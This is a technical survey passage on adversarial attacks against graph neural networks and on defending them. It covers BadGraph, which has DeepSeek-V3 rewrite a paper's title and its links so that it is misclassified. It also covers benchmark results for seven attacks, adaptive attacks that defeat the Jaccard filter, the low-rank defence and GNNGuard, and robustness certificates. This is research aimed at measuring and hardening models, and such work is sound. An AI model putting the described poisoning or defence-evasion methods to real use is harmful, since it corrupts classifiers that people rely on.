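1. A graph network trained by the attacker gives every node a vector, and the attack shortlists the five nodes least similar to the target.
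2. The language model DeepSeek-V3 picks the target's most closely related neighbour, and the attack deletes that link.
3. The model picks the least related paper on the shortlist, and the attack links it to the target.
4. The model finds a keyword for the new neighbour's category and rewrites the target's title to include it, keeping some of the original words.

For example, the model linked a paper on blind signal separation to one on type systems in genetic programming. The attack costs about $0.0009 per target.

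Chen, Wang and colleagues tested it on Cora, ogbn-arxiv and a 54,025-node part of Products, with 1,000 targets on each of the two larger graphs. The main test used five GNN designs and three kinds of text features. TF-IDF weights words by their rarity, SBERT is a pretrained sentence encoder, and TAPE has GPT-3.5 write explanations of each text, then fine-tunes a smaller language model on the texts and explanations. They also had two language models classify the nodes directly. The table shows accuracy on Cora.

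| Classifier | No attack | Edges only | Title only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, TF-IDF | 85.5% | 78.7% | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| GCN, SBERT | 87.1% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 56.0% |
| GCN, TAPE | 89.7% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 67.0% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 76.3% is the relative drop for DeepSeek-V3 on Cora. GCNs lost far less, and only 4 to 8 points on ogbn-arxiv. Other designs lost more on that dataset, and a graph isomorphism network, which sums the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, fell from 77.7% to 25.2% with TAPE features.

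Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. The prompt is to write a new paper that fits the other category, but the test still scores the answer against the old label, so a classifier that follows the new title could be right about the paper it now describes. This matters most for DeepSeek-V3, where changing the title causes nearly all the damage.

The evidence that the attack is hard to notice is also weak. On ogbn-arxiv, the share of edges joining similar nodes barely changed, but it couldn't have changed much, because the attack on 1,000 targets altered only 0.17% of the edges. This graph-wide measure is little help in judging whether one paper's new title and citation look odd.

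### Do language models make graph networks more robust?

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) reach a more reassuring result in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* They built 24 networks by pairing eight ways of using language models to produce features with three GNN designs (GCN, graph attention network and GraphSAGE), and compared them with networks that use simple word features. They trained all the networks on altered data from Cora, PubMed, and parts of Products and Tape-arxiv23. Tape-arxiv23 contains papers from 2023 or later, which many of the language models can't have seen in training.

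Six attacks changed edges. The targeted ones, including Nettack and SGA, made one to five changes per target, and the global ones changed 5% to 40% of the edges. The table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

| Graph | Word features, clean | Word features, attacked | TAPE, clean | TAPE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.6% | 81.7% | 78.0% |
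| PubMed | 86.2% | 74.1% | 93.1% | 84.9% |
| Products (part) | 66.0% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| Tape-arxiv23 (part) | 57.7% | 51.0% | 74.5% | 71.3% |

TAPE lost a smaller share of its accuracy on every graph, but not every language model had this effect. After five Nettack changes per target on Cora, TAPE lost 21.3% of its clean accuracy, a GCN with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large features lost 31.9%, and a GCN with word features lost 32.0%. The GCN with OpenAI's features was still more accurate after the attack than the one with word features, at 61.1% against 58.2%, because it started higher.

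The targeted tests also covered only nodes with more than ten links, whose predicted labels are the hardest to change. The attackers did not know which features the victim model used, so an attack designed against TAPE's features could do better.

Three further attacks, which inserted typos, swapped words or paraphrased sentences, did much less harm than the edge attacks. For the word-feature networks, the largest relative loss in accuracy was 7.9% under paraphrasing, compared with 15.5% under Metattack. Adding paraphrased text to Metattack's edge changes strengthened the attack only in some cases. It lowered the accuracy of a GCN with features from E5-Large, a fine-tuned text encoder, from 84.7% to 77.1% on PubMed, but TAPE's accuracy on Cora rose slightly.

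Both 2026 studies found that richer text features help against older attacks that change only edges. On Cora, PGD lowered Chen, Wang and colleagues' GCN by 7.8 points with TF-IDF features and 6.1 with TAPE. The studies' results on text attacks differ, largely because they attack different things. Ma and colleagues altered only the training nodes' text, a tenth of the graph, and tried to preserve its meaning, so the test nodes' text stayed clean. BadGraph rewrites the target's title to change its topic. Its results suggest that a better encoder can even help the attacker, since the GCN fell further with SBERT features than with TF-IDF. A sentence encoder may pick up the new topic more readily than a word count does.

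Ma and colleagues also chose text and edge changes separately, while BadGraph directs both at the same false neighbour. The attack was weaker when Chen, Wang and colleagues used different neighbours for the title and the link. The GCN with SBERT features on Cora kept 63.9% accuracy instead of 56.0%, and the graph isomorphism network kept 71.0% instead of 47.0%.

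## How much harm do attacks do in controlled tests, and which defences hold?

Most published success rates come from the people who designed the attack, and each group chose its own target nodes, data splits and network settings. In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark that tests seven attacks with the same procedure. It took 453,461 training runs, including 354,501 to tune the networks before any attack.

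### Seven attacks under one set of rules

The attacks are Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and L1D-RND, a deliberately naive baseline that uses neither a surrogate model nor gradients. For each change, L1D-RND adds or deletes a link with equal probability. To add a link, it samples nodes not linked to the target and connects the target to the one with the most links. To delete a link, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total feature values.

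Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are homophilic, Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages, and the sixth graph is ogbn-arxiv. On the five smaller graphs, Ngo and colleagues drew five random splits and tuned every model separately on each split. The attackers knew the graph and the training labels but had to design their attacks on a surrogate model.

Each run attacked 50 nodes that the network had classified correctly: the ten with the most edges, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten chosen at random. The table shows the share of these nodes that a GCN misclassified, without retraining, after the attack changed one edge. A dash means the attack ran out of memory or did not finish within 120 hours.

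| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 24.9% | 21.9% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 25.5% | 35.6% | – | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% | – | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 25.5% | 34.1% | – | 47.7% | 44.0% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 23.3% | 69.9% | 58.0% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 23.5% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 52.0% | 45.5% |
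| GOttack | 28.5% | 25.6% | 35.9% | – | 13.3% | 23.5% |

On Cora, the six optimised attacks flip the predictions for 26% to 32% of the targets by changing one edge, at least twice as many as the baseline. Each rate varied by about four points between runs, so the attacks' ranking means little. With five changes, attacks succeeded on about 70% of targets on Cora and Citeseer. Retraining on the altered graph makes attacks slightly more successful, raising Nettack's success rate with one change from 27.8% to 32.5%, averaged over the three homophilic graphs and four undefended networks.

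Only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished on ogbn-arxiv. FGA and PGD ran out of memory, and Nettack needed about 21 minutes for a single target. With five changes, SGA flipped 58.7% of the GCN's targets, PR-BCD 39.3% and the baseline 36.7%. Against GraphSAGE, a network with separate weights for a node's own vector, the baseline flipped 34.7% and PR-BCD only 28.0%. When an optimised attack does no better than a near-random one, its failure to flip a target is poor evidence that the network is robust.

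### How the choice of targets inflated success

Many earlier tests copied Nettack's mix of targets, which contains few well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues broke success down by the target's number of links, averaging Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over the four undefended networks:

| Links of the target | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88% | 79% | 61% | 50% | 31% | 6% |
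| Citeseer | 84% | 71% | 47% | 26% | 35% | 0% |

High-degree (well-connected) nodes are clearly harder to attack, although the figures for them are noisy. In the tests with retraining on the homophilic graphs, attacks flipped only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets, even though the networks had no defence. Attacks on features also succeeded far less often on high-degree nodes (11.9%) than on low-degree ones (94.9%).

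Choosing some of the targets by degree lowered attack success by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 15 on PubMed. For PR-BCD with three changes against a GCN on PubMed, the difference was 26 points. Not tuning the networks also distorted results, by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19 in single cases. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned networks were generally easier to attack.

The benchmark's targets are not representative either, because a fifth come from the very top of the degree ranking and a fifth from the very bottom. The 26% to 32% on Cora therefore does not estimate the share of all papers whose predicted class one edge could change.

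How much a node's links protect it also depends on how one sets the budget, the number of changes the attacker may make. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues scaled the budget to each target's number of links, and well-connected nodes lost their advantage. Five changes flipped the predictions for nodes with five links as often as one change did for nodes with one link. The number of changes an attack needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the target's links, which agrees with the voting arithmetic. A fixed budget seems the better model for an attacker who has to pay for every fake link.

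Well-connected nodes can also be useful to an attacker who wants to disturb the whole graph. Mafi and colleagues prove this for a linearised GCN when the total size of the feature changes is limited. The attack that shifts the network's outputs most changes each node's features by an amount proportional to the square root of its normalised degree, so a node of degree 16 gets twice the change of a node of degree 4.

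### When neighbours usually differ

One changed edge flips an average of 34.0% of targets on the heterophilic graphs and 27.8% on the homophilic ones, across the seven attacks and the undefended networks. With five changed edges, the average is higher on the homophilic graphs, at 52.2% compared with 46.9% on the heterophilic ones.

The best attack also differs between homophilic and heterophilic graphs. Of the seven attacks, Nettack has the best average rank on homophilic graphs (1.6) but the second worst on heterophilic graphs (5.5), where FGA ranks first. Nettack's poor result is surprising because Zhu and colleagues found many single changes by Nettack that worked on two other heterophilic graphs. The cause may be specific to these Wikipedia networks. Even the naive baseline beats Nettack on them, though its results on Squirrel varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points around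 a mean of 25%. If an evaluation ran only Nettack on such a graph, an undefended GCN would look almost perfectly robust.

### How the defences work

Many defences try to reduce the influence of false edges before or during the averaging. The Jaccard filter of Wu and colleagues deletes edges between nodes that share too few words. The low-rank defence of Entezari and colleagues keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix. Both methods clean the graph once and then train an ordinary GCN on it.

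GNNGuard repeats the cleaning before every layer. It computes the cosine similarity between the current vectors of each pair of linked nodes, deletes edges whose similarity is below 0.1, and gives the remaining edges weights that grow with their similarity. It then blends these weights with those of the previous layer so they do not change abruptly. Because it compares the vectors inside the network, it can use information about a node's surroundings as well as the node's own words.

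Robust aggregation leaves the edges in place and changes how the incoming vectors are averaged. The Soft Median, by Geisler and colleagues, gives each vector a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the median. In the earlier example, one false vote at −1 makes the plain mean negative despite three true votes at +0.3. With a temperature of 0.5 (which controls how fast the weights shrink), the Soft Median gives the false vote a weight of e^(−1.3/0.5) = 0.07 against 1 for each true vote, and the result is +0.27.

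RUNG, a defence from 2024, penalises differences between linked nodes, but the penalty stops growing once the difference is large. Beyond that point, a false neighbour no longer pulls on the target. In older robust methods based on absolute differences, the pull stays constant however different the neighbour is, which biases the result when there are many false edges. However, the four false votes in the example still outnumber the three true ones, so no rule that follows the majority can classify the target correctly.

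GRAND instead relies on training the network with the features of randomly chosen nodes hidden and the rest averaged over several hops, penalising it when its predictions differ between copies with different features hidden.

The table shows the average success of the seven attacks with one changed edge, again without retraining. A dash means Ngo and colleagues have no result, in some cases because the run exceeded their time limit.

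| Network | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 26.7% | 25.4% | 30.6% | 38.9% | 36.9% |
| GCN with Jaccard filter | 20.8% | 19.6% | 28.5% | – | – |
| GRAND | 16.3% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| RUNG | 18.6% | 18.6% | – | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 31.4% | 0.0% |

GNNGuard is by far the best defence on the homophilic graphs. Its average there is 5.0% with one changed edge, or 5.9% after retraining, and it stays below 18% with five changes.

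Its results on the heterophilic graphs are harder to interpret. On Chameleon it deleted every edge, so no edge attack could have an effect. Success rates count only targets that the network classified correctly before the attack, so a network that ignores the graph gets a perfect score however inaccurate it is. On Squirrel, four of the attacks had the same success rate after retraining, 35.7%, whether they changed one edge or five, so the errors there probably have little to do with which edges the attacker chose. RUNG's very low rates on these graphs may also come partly from discarding most edges, and they rise after retraining to 13.6% on Squirrel and 12.3% on Chameleon.

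The results for GRAND also call for caution, because the naive baseline was the strongest attack on it in 26 of 30 tests on the homophilic graphs. The optimised attacks' changes were designed against a plain GCN or its linear version, and they evidently work poorly against GRAND.

### Attackers who know the defence

Ngo and colleagues assume that attackers do not know which defence they face, and they do not study attacks built to defeat a particular defence. They did run PR-BCD directly against two defended networks, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and the results differed only marginally from those of the surrogate version. They did not test GNNGuard this way, so its 5% was measured only against attackers who do not know it is in use.

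Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by mechanism and, before running any experiment, picked one from each category, usually the most cited. The exception was graph cleaning, from which they took both the Jaccard filter and the low-rank defence. The other five were ProGNN (which learns a cleaned graph during training), GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN (the benchmark's RobustGCN) and the Soft Median. The team retuned the defences to make them as robust as possible, so that bad settings would not explain a failure.

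The Jaccard filter took half an hour to break, because the attacker only has to restrict the search to edges that the filter keeps. The false neighbours then share some words with the target, but they belong to other classes as often as in attacks on a plain GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues took three days to break the low-rank defence, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the graph. Those patterns depend mostly on a few well-connected nodes, so a false edge that ends at one of them survives the filter. The researchers estimated how much of each possible edge would survive and multiplied the edge's gradient by that number. Changing 2% of the edges, about 100 in their version of Cora, reduced the defended network's accuracy to below 24%. The filter left the network far less accurate under attack than an undefended GCN.

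In GNNGuard, an edge below the similarity threshold has no influence on the output, so its gradient is zero and a gradient-based attacker can't tell whether adding it would help. Moving the threshold to a different step of the calculation during the attack restores the gradients, while the final test uses the unchanged defence. The resulting attacks added false neighbours with features very similar to the target's and deleted more edges than attacks on a GCN did.

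To compare results across budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges. For global attacks they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. This area shows how long the graph remains worth using as the attack grows. For single targets they used the whole area under the curve. The main findings on Cora and Citeseer were:

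- Adaptive attacks reduced the measured robustness by 40% on average, compared with attacks prepared on an ordinary GCN.
- The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.
- Almost half of the defences did worse than a tuned GCN without any defence, and most of the others were about level with it.
- GRAND and the Soft Median kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their developers had reported.

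GNNGuard is not among the exceptions. The two studies are compatible, since the benchmark measures attacks prepared on a surrogate and the adaptive tests measure a worst case. The worst case is the safer guide for a defender, because attackers may have read about any published defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues also ran each attack against the other networks, and the attack designed for a network was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases. Ready-made attacks can therefore show that a defence is weak, but surviving them doesn't show that it is strong.

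Unlike in image classification, the defences with higher accuracy on the clean graph were also more robust.

*GPromptShield* (2026) gives the same explanation for why defences keep failing. A defence built on one property of false edges, such as low similarity, fails once the attacker adds edges without that property. The paper suggests instead training a detector on false edges that an attack generates. This avoids choosing a property in advance, but the detector still learns from particular attacks, so it needs testing against new ones.

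### Training on attacked graphs

At each step of adversarial training, the defender attacks the current network, then updates the weights on the altered graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues left this defence out of their tests, partly because it needs a clean graph to start from. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, the training may reinforce the damage.

Gosch and colleagues found further problems in earlier work, including that the transductive setting lets models memorise. In one transductive test on Cora, an adversarially trained network kept almost the same accuracy however many edges the attacker changed, because it had learnt to use only the features and had memorised which features went with which predicted label. Training a GCN on attacked graphs without those predicted labels sometimes made it less robust than ordinary training.

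If the attack budget in adversarial training lets the attacker rewire whole neighbourhoods, the network learns to ignore the graph almost entirely. Gosch and colleagues therefore limited the changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down.

They also argued that the GCN is too rigid to benefit much, because its averaging rule is fixed. They used GPRGNN, which first computes a vector for each node from its features and then combines the averages over 0, 1, 2 and more hops:

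Z = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … )

H holds the vectors computed from the node features, and training sets the weights γ. If false edges make the neighbours unreliable, training can shift weight to the node's own vector or change how the model uses more distant nodes.

The table shows accuracy on Citeseer for test nodes that were absent during training. The LR-BCD attack ran directly against each trained network, with changes equal to 10% or 25% of the edges at the attacked nodes.

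| Network | Training | No attack | 10% changed | 25% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| Soft Median | Ordinary | 72.9% | 64.2% | 61.5% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 58.9% | 50.8% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7% | 70.4% | 70.1% |

Adversarial training and the flexible network help much more together than either does alone. On Cora-ML, the combination kept 74.4% accuracy at the larger budget, while an ordinary GCN fell to 48.5%. On Squirrel, it kept 33.8% against the GCN's 15.8%, although its accuracy on the clean graph was four points lower than the GCN's.

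These are some of the best results for any defence against an attack on the actual network, but the local budget makes the test milder than it looks. No edge may change at a node with one link, and only one may change at a node with two or three. Ngo and colleagues found these nodes the easiest to flip. With only a global budget, an adversarially trained GPRGNN had 64.3% accuracy at 25%, far above the GCN's 38.0%. The test attacks also come from the same family as the training attacks, so a different kind of attack might do more damage.

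Recent defences have begun to include adaptive tests. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on the attacked graph and uses it to add new labelled nodes with cleaner edges. The false edges stay in the graph but are diluted, and on Citeseer, 785 synthetic edges reduce the perturbation density from 25% to about 20.6%. The paper describes its gains over a strong existing defence as modest but consistent, and cites tests with adaptive attacks in support. Its theorem applies to a linear classifier on the generator's internal vectors, so it gives no guarantee for the final network.

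To defend against feature attacks, Mafi and colleagues use their formula for the worst change to a linearised GCN in adversarial training. This removes the need to search for a new attack at every training step, which is the most computationally demanding part of adversarial training. On Cora and Citeseer, the method recovered a substantial part of the accuracy that their own attack had removed. This is weaker evidence than a test against an attack designed to get around the defence, because the training and the attack come from the same formula.

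### Why a failed attack is not enough

Each attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness. If the best known attack leaves 70% of nodes correctly classified, the best possible attack leaves at most 70% and could leave far fewer. Better attacks lowered this bound for the seven defences, but failing to find a better attack doesn't prove that none exists.

A robustness certificate instead gives a lower bound on robustness. It covers every change within the budget, including those an attacker with full knowledge of the defence would choose and those no existing attack would find. To produce one, the defender has to bound the worst possible margin without checking each altered graph.

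## How can one prove that no allowed feature change flips a node?

A certificate rests on the node's worst-case margin, the smallest classification margin that any allowed change can produce. Feature changes leave the edges alone, so only the feature matrix varies. Let F′ hold the logits that the trained network computes from altered features X′, and let y be the reference class of target t. The worst-case margin against a rival class c is

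m(c) = smallest value of F′(t, y) − F′(t, c) over all allowed X′

If m(c) is positive for every class c other than y, no allowed change can make another class score higher than y, and the node is certified. Cora-ML has seven classes, so this takes six minimisations per node.

Trying every feature change is infeasible, as it is for edges. If a target has 36 papers within two hops, counting itself, there are about 3 × 10⁵¹ ways to change 12 of their word entries.

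A positive lower bound on the worst-case margin is enough to certify a node, though. Suppose the true margin is 0.4. A quick calculation that proves it is at least 0.1 certifies the node just as well as the exact value would. A looser bound of −0.2 leaves the node undecided, since the true margin could be on either side of zero. Proving that the node is not robust requires an allowed change that flips the real network's prediction. So a node can be certified robust, proven non-robust or undecided, and a better method leaves fewer nodes undecided.

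In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann published the first method for graph neural networks that can prove no allowed feature change will alter a node's predicted class. It covers changes to 0/1 word features after training, when the network's weights are fixed.

### A smaller graph and two budgets

The method first cuts the graph down to the target's two-hop neighbourhood, which doesn't affect the result when only features change. The first layer then computes hidden vectors only for the target and its direct neighbours, and the second layer computes only the target's logits.

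Certificates for image classifiers usually allow every pixel to change by a tiny amount. That makes little sense for a word that is either present or absent, so Zügner and Günnemann limit the number of changes instead, to Q words in total and q per node. Setting q to 1% of the features gives about 29 words on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. Their main results use Q = 12, so the per-node limit matters only on PubMed, and on the other two graphs the attacker may make all twelve changes to one node.

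### Sorting the losses

The proof is easy for a network without the ReLU, such as Nettack's surrogate, because each word flip changes the margin by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips. Only flips that lower the margin help the attacker.

To find the worst attack, take the q largest losses at each node, pool them, and add up the Q largest in the pool. Suppose a target's margin is 1.0, the possible losses are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 at the target itself, and 0.45 and 0.2 at a neighbour. The table gives the worst-case margin:

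| Local budget | Q = 1 | Q = 2 | Q = 3 | Q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| q = 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.55 |
| q = 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.65 |

With q = 1, the attacker can reduce the margin by at most 0.5 at the target and 0.45 at the neighbour, a total of 0.95, so the node is certified for any Q. With q = 2 and Q = 3, the attacker can reduce it by 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, a total of 1.35, and the node flips. This calculation is exact for a linear network, so no node is left undecided.

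### Boxing in the ReLU

Because of the ReLU, the effect of one flip depends on the others. If a hidden value is −1 and one flip raises it by 0.8, the ReLU still outputs 0, but a second flip that adds another 0.8 raises the output to 0.6.

Zügner and Günnemann therefore first compute the range that each hidden number can take before the ReLU, from a lowest value R to a highest value S. In the first layer, the hidden number is itself a weighted sum of word entries, so the same sorting rule gives both ends exactly. If R is at least zero, the ReLU passes the number through unchanged. If S is at most zero, the output is always 0. Only a number whose range straddles zero causes trouble. For these, the method replaces the ReLU's output h for an input ĥ by three inequalities:

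h ≥ 0,  h ≥ ĥ,  h ≤ S(ĥ − R)/(S − R)

The linear constraints define a triangle, the convex envelope of the ReLU, which is the smallest convex region that contains its graph over the input range. If the input range runs from R = −1 to S = 3, an input of 0 may give any output from 0 to 0.75, although the real ReLU gives 0. The relaxed problem allows every output the real network can produce and some it can't, so its minimum is never above the true worst-case margin.

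The method also lets each word entry take any value between 0 and 1. The whole problem is then to minimise a linear expression under linear constraints. This is called a linear program, and solvers handle it efficiently.

A toy network shows how much the relaxation gives away. The target has no neighbours and lacks two words, x₁ and x₂, and the attacker may add both. The network computes

û = 1 + 2x₁ − 2x₂ and v̂ = 1 + 2x₁, then u = max(û, 0) and v = max(v̂, 0)

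margin = u − 0.5v + 1.1

The margin is 1.6 with neither word, 2.6 with x₁ alone, 0.6 with x₂ alone and 0.6 with both, so the true worst-case margin is 0.6. The linear program has a minimum of 0.1, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, where û is zero. Because this lower bound is positive, it certifies the node.

The 2019 paper includes a proof that the program always has a whole-number optimum, so that allowing fractional words never lowers the minimum. The toy network is a counterexample, since with whole words the relaxed ReLU still gives 0.6. Every certificate remains valid, but the bound is more cautious than the paper implies.

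### Any point of the dual is a valid bound

Solving a linear program for every node and every rival class is slow. But each linear program has a dual, a matching maximisation problem in which every feasible point has a value no higher than the original minimum. Any feasible point with a positive value therefore proves that no allowed feature change flips the node to that rival class, so the defender does not need to find the best one.

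The dual replaces each straddling ReLU with a straight line and works backwards from the margin to the words, much as backpropagation does. Where a smaller hidden value would reduce the margin, the line must lie below the ReLU, as any line h = Ωĥ with slope Ω between 0 and 1 does. Where a larger value would reduce it, the dual uses the top edge of the triangle. Once every ReLU is a line, the network is linear, and the sorting rule gives the worst case directly.

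In the toy network, u raises the margin, so it needs a line from below:

margin ≥ Ω(1 + 2x₁ − 2x₂) − 0.5(1 + 2x₁) + 1.1

With Ω = 3/4, the right-hand side is 1.35 + 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂, which can fall to −0.15. With Ω = 1/2, it is 1.1 − x₂, which can't fall below 0.1. Both bounds are correct, but only the slope Ω = 1/2 certifies the node.

Zügner and Günnemann can search for the best slopes by gradient ascent, but they mostly use the default Ω = S/(S − R), which is 3/4 here. A certificate then takes about as much computation as running the small network once per class. The default slopes weaken the certificates only slightly. Compared with optimized slopes, they lowered the largest Q for which a node could be certified by an average of 0.54 on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed.

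The same calculation also suggests an attack, which is to flip the words that the sorting rule picks. The method applies these flips to the real features and runs the real network. If the prediction changes, the node is provably non-robust. For the toy network with Ω = 3/4, the rule picks x₂, and the real margin is then 0.6, so the attack fails. Since the bound is also negative, the default slope leaves this node undecided. If the constant in the margin were 0.4 instead of 1.1, adding x₂ would bring the margin to −0.1 and prove the node non-robust.

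### How many nodes are safe after ordinary training

Zügner and Günnemann trained two-layer GCNs with 32 hidden units on 10% of the labels. At Q = 12, they certified 54% of the nodes on Cora-ML and found a working attack on about a quarter, leaving roughly a fifth undecided. On Citeseer, they certified 17% and could flip two thirds, leaving roughly a sixth undecided. Across all three graphs and all budgets, the undecided share never exceeded 30%, which is good for a method that makes one backward pass per class.

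The Citeseer result is worse than one would guess from the attack by Mafi and colleagues, which flipped only 19.5% of Citeseer targets by changing five words at the target itself. The two experiments differ in more than the budget, but changing twelve words anywhere in a neighbourhood is evidently a serious threat on Citeseer.

Nodes in uniform neighbourhoods are the easiest to certify. On Cora-ML, for almost every node certified for Q of 50 or more, the network assigned at least 80% of the neighbourhood to the same class. Nodes of medium degree were the most robust. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that a node with few neighbours depends heavily on each of them, while one with many neighbours gives the attacker more places to make changes. Under edge attacks, by contrast, every extra genuine link makes the target harder to flip.

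### Training the network to be certifiable

The dual bound, including the ranges R and S, is differentiable, so the defender can train the weights to increase it. One way is to replace the margins in the cross-entropy loss with the bounds, as earlier work did for other neural networks. This robust cross-entropy rewards a larger worst-case margin even when the node is already safe, which makes the network overconfident.

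Zügner and Günnemann use a robust hinge loss instead. If g(t, c) is the lower bound on node t's margin against class c, the loss is

sum over rival classes c of max(0, M − g(t, c))

The robustness term falls to zero once every bound reaches the required margin M, and stays there if the bounds increase further. The training objective also includes the ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, computed with the exact network, so the relaxation affects only the robustness term.

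The hinge loss can also cover unlabelled nodes, using the network's current prediction as the reference class. Because that prediction may be wrong, the required margin is smaller for unlabelled nodes, at M = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, than for labelled nodes, at M = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. In a two-class problem these margins correspond to probabilities of 60% and 90%. An unlabelled node whose weakest bound is 0.1 adds 0.31 to the loss, and one whose weakest bound is 0.5 adds nothing. Training runs on the labelled nodes until it converges, then continues on all nodes.

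The table shows networks trained for Q = 12, averaged over five random splits. Accuracy is for the unlabelled nodes.

| Graph | Training | Certified at Q = 12 | Average largest certified Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 54% | 16.4 | 83% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 77% | 38.6 | 83% |
| | Hinge, labelled nodes | 74% | 32.5 | 83% |
| | Hinge, all nodes | 91% | 35.6 | 83% |
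| Citeseer | Ordinary | 17% | 6.8 | 67% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 58% | 18.6 | 69% |
| | Hinge, labelled nodes | 54% | 15.5 | 68% |
| | Hinge, all nodes | 76% | 18.5 | 68% |
| PubMed | Ordinary | 15% | 5.8 | 86% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 62% | 50.7 | 84% |
| | Hinge, labelled nodes | 62% | 48.6 | 85% |
| | Hinge, all nodes | 63% | 47.6 | 86% |

Including the unlabelled nodes raises the certified share by 17 points on Cora-ML and 22 on Citeseer, but by only one point on PubMed. Robust cross-entropy gives a slightly higher average radius on all three graphs. It pushes some nodes far beyond the budget but leaves more nodes short of it.

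Accuracy barely drops, which is unusual for robust training. On Citeseer, even training for Q = 48 lowered accuracy on the unlabelled nodes only from 68% to 66%, though accuracy on the labelled nodes fell from 99% to 87%.

Some of the certified predictions must be wrong. On Citeseer, the network classifies about 71% of all nodes correctly, labelled and unlabelled, but 76% have a certificate, so at least about 5% are misclassified and certified to stay that way under any allowed feature change. The training loss also includes the same unlabelled nodes that are used for testing. Their certificates are valid proofs, but the experiment doesn't show that nodes added to the graph later would be equally robust. Gosch and colleagues' objections to transductive tests of adversarial training are a reason to test this.

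### Tighter bounds with polyhedra

Later work has tried to shrink the undecided group. One approach uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that passes a description of a whole set of inputs through a computation one step at a time. Liu, Peng and colleagues applied it to GCNs in 2020. Their method describes the possible outputs of the first layer instead of the possible inputs, which avoids having to describe word features that can only be 0 or 1.

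The simplest description gives each hidden number its own range, but it can be very loose. In the toy network, u lies between 0 and 3 and v between 1 and 3. Setting u to its lowest value and v to its highest gives a margin of 0 − 1.5 + 1.1 = −0.4. No real input produces both values, because v is highest only if x₁ is present, and u can reach 0 only if x₁ is absent.

Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying robustness of graph convolutional networks for node perturbation*, describe the possible values with polyhedra, regions bounded by linear inequalities. The method gives each hidden number a linear expression as a lower bound and another as an upper bound, and it bounds each ReLU from below with a single line. When it substitutes these expressions into the margin, the effects of a shared word partly cancel. Here û and v̂ both contain the term 2x₁, and with a slope of 1/2, x₁ drops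 out of the margin.

| How the toy network's u is bounded from below | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges for u and v | −0.40 |
| Line with slope 0 | −0.40 |
| Line with slope 1 | −0.40 |
| Line with slope 3/4 (the 2019 default) | −0.15 |
| Line with slope 1/2 | 0.10 |
| Exact calculation | 0.60 |

The 2019 dual also tracks shared words, so the advantage over it has to come from better lines or better ranges. The table shows that the choice of line alone can determine whether a node is certified. Chen, Marussy and colleagues report bounds that are both tighter and faster to compute, and they use them in training to make the network more robust. Getting both is useful because searching for better slopes in the 2019 method takes extra time.

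Tighter bounds can raise the certified share only to a limit, because a node with a known working attack cannot be certified. For the ordinary GCNs above at Q = 12, even a perfect method could raise it only from 54% to about 75% on Cora-ML, and from 17% to about a third on Citeseer. Robust training raised it by more than that on both graphs.

### Exact answers, at a price

An exact verifier leaves no node undecided if it finishes. But exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard in general, so the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

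*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes GNNev, a tool that uses a solver to check whether any allowed change lets a rival class catch up with the target's class. If the solver proves that none does, the node is robust. To keep the problem small, GNNev first encodes only the last layer and lets the hidden values vary freely within their ranges. If the rival can't catch up even then, the proof is done. Otherwise GNNev adds the previous layer and tries again. It accepts a solution as a real attack only when all layers are encoded. On the toy network, the first round would find a margin of −0.4, and the second would correct this to 0.6 and certify the node.

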